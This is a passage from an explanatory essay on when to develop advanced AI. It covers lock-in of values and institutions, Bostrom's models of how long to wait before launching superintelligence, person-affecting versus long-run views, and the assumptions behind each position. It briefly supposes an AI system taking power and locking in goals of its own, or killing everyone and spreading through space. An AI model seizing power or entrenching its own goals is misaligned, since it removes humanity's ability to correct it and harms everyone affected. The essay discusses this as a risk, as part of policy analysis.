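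The last of these might apply across space. An attacker would have to cross light-years, probably in full view of the defender, so MacAskill thinks star systems are more likely than not to be easy to defend. If so, whoever claimed a system first could keep it indefinitely, and the rules for making those first claims would have very long-lasting effects. He isn't confident about this, and nobody has experience that could test it.

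A government wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. If it could hold power for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it succeeds depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the periods keep doubling in length. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, it has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the chance of losing power starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the government has an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

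Permanent lock-in is worth taking seriously because the technologies in the table would remove the forces that ended earlier cases of lock-in. Petrol kept its lead in cars for about a century, until new batteries and government policy weakened it. Without new technology or rival governments, its lead might never have weakened.

The argument is weaker as a forecast. Several of the mechanisms need AI that reliably pursues a fixed goal for centuries, and developers are far from building it, as the incidents behind OpenAI's training pauses showed. But unreliable AI might not make the future more open, because if an AI system took power with goals of its own, the same mechanisms might preserve those goals instead.

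If values and institutions do become fixed around the time advanced AI arrives, their condition at that time matters most. Delay helps if people improve them in the meantime and does harm if they get worse. Speeding up AI just before then could also have a permanent effect, even if the head start soon fades, because, as Grace argues, it changes which kind of AI people build.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests slowing any period in which AI rapidly improves itself, because this could postpone many lasting decisions at once. Forethought admits that this would be difficult, since rivals might break an agreement and software is hard to regulate. The paper also suggests time limits on major new laws and treaties. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent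 ones after five years. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

### What waiting costs people alive today

On the total view, the people who die while waiting for better medicine account for a tiny part of the value at stake. Person-affecting views give these people much more weight. On such views, our obligations are mainly to people who already exist, and it is no loss to anyone if possible future people are never born.

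Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone who counts only benefits to existing people should care much more about speed, since those people can benefit only if advanced technology arrives before they die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk someone with this view should accept. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

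In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence would either kill everyone or lead to medicine that keeps everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them an average of 1,400 more years. If the chance of disaster is *x*, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

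These thresholds compare launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. His formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
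| 50% | no wait | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when the initial risk is high and safety progress is moderately fast, because waiting is usually pointless if progress is very slow and doesn't need to be long if progress is very fast.

The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. In it, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, a rate based on an average of 40 remaining years with deaths spread evenly. But 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. At that rate, the wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The right wait is probably somewhat shorter, because people get older in the meantime.

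The choice between ethical views makes an even larger difference. All the rows below start from the same 20 per cent risk, which falls by 10 per cent a year.

| What people try to maximise | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people alive today, if 2.5% die each year | 8 months | 19% |
| Years of life for people alive today, if 0.8% die each year | 11 years | 6% |
| The chance of a long future, with a yearly risk of 0.1% from other catastrophes | 29 years | 1% |
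| The value of a billion-year future, with no other risks | 160 years | about 1 in 100 million |

Nobody could count on safety research cutting the risk by a tenth every year for 160 years, or on every country waiting that long. The 29-year row is more realistic because it includes the danger of waiting while nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already exist. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the risk from AI against other dangers. It concludes that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should be willing to accept a higher risk.

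Bostrom's more detailed models support a short pause, often of months or a few years, once developers have a system they could deploy, because researchers can then study the system itself. In some versions, people should also hurry to reach that stage. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects or turn into a permanent ban, and he doesn't recommend any particular policy.

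The case for existing people is serious, and concern for the long run isn't enough to dismiss it. Its weakness is that it gives almost no weight to anyone born later. Someone who accepted it completely would take a large risk of ending humanity to give people alive now much longer lives. Many people would refuse, including some who expected to benefit, because they care about future grandchildren or want human civilisation to continue.

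Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the interests of possible future generations. In a LessWrong reply that appears to be his, he says he wouldn't endorse this person-affecting view on its own. He sees it as one possible member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views each have some influence. This keeps a billion years of future lives from outweighing everyone alive today, as they would if the views were simply added together.

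### Whether anyone can predict such distant effects

Some advocates of faster AI reject the long-run comparison. They argue that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, so we should judge AI policy by its effects on people alive today, as we do with other policies. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, and few people would support a war because of benefits it might bring in a million years.

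This approach can still support delay. Even if AI would immediately prevent all of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day, delaying it by a year would lead to about 62 million more deaths. Reducing the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would save about 800 million of today's eight billion people in expectation, which would justify a one-year delay. A ten-year delay that reduced the risk by one point would save only about 80 million people in expectation and could lead to up to 620 million more deaths. The break-even point is roughly 0.8 percentage points of risk reduction for each year of delay.

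The objection is strong against claims that a particular AI design will make life better a million years from now. It is weaker against efforts to prevent extinction, which require predicting only a near-term danger. The case for speed also depends on uncertain predictions, including one that AI will greatly extend lives within a few decades.

Advocates of speed also point out that AI systems, unlike an asteroid, might build a civilisation of their own and spread through space after killing everyone, so the future wouldn't necessarily be empty. How much this matters depends on whether those systems would have experiences and good lives, which nobody knows. If their civilisation were half as valuable as ours would have been, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth 5,000 years at the final level in the million-year example.

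They also doubt that delay would make AI much safer, because aircraft and anaesthetics became safer as people used them and fixed the faults. People can probably fix many faults in AI the same way, but they could not learn from a failure that killed everyone.

### What each conclusion assumes

Each side's conclusion depends on facts about the world as well as on values:

| Conclusion | Main factual assumption | What would count against it |
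|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk of catastrophe matters far more than speed | Humanity could last much longer than any delay, and people can reduce the risk | Precautions turn out not to change the risk |
| Speeding up all progress is good in the long run | It doesn't bring humanity's end closer, or it shortens a dangerous period | New technologies add more danger than they remove |
| The direction of AI matters more than its date | Early differences last, and nobody would correct them later | Developers regularly abandon early designs, and countries reverse early rules |
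| Superintelligence should come soon for the sake of people alive today | It would greatly extend their lives, and waiting would reduce the risk only slowly | Ageing proves hard to treat, or safety improves quickly during pauses |
| We should judge AI only by its near-term effects | Nobody can predict which effects will last | People find a permanent danger that they can clearly reduce |

Developers could start measuring how much safety improves during a pause by running the same safety tests before and after it. Outside evaluators could keep some of the tests secret so that nobody could train for them. The results would show whether the pause had improved safety in ways the tests can detect, but not how likely a catastrophe is.
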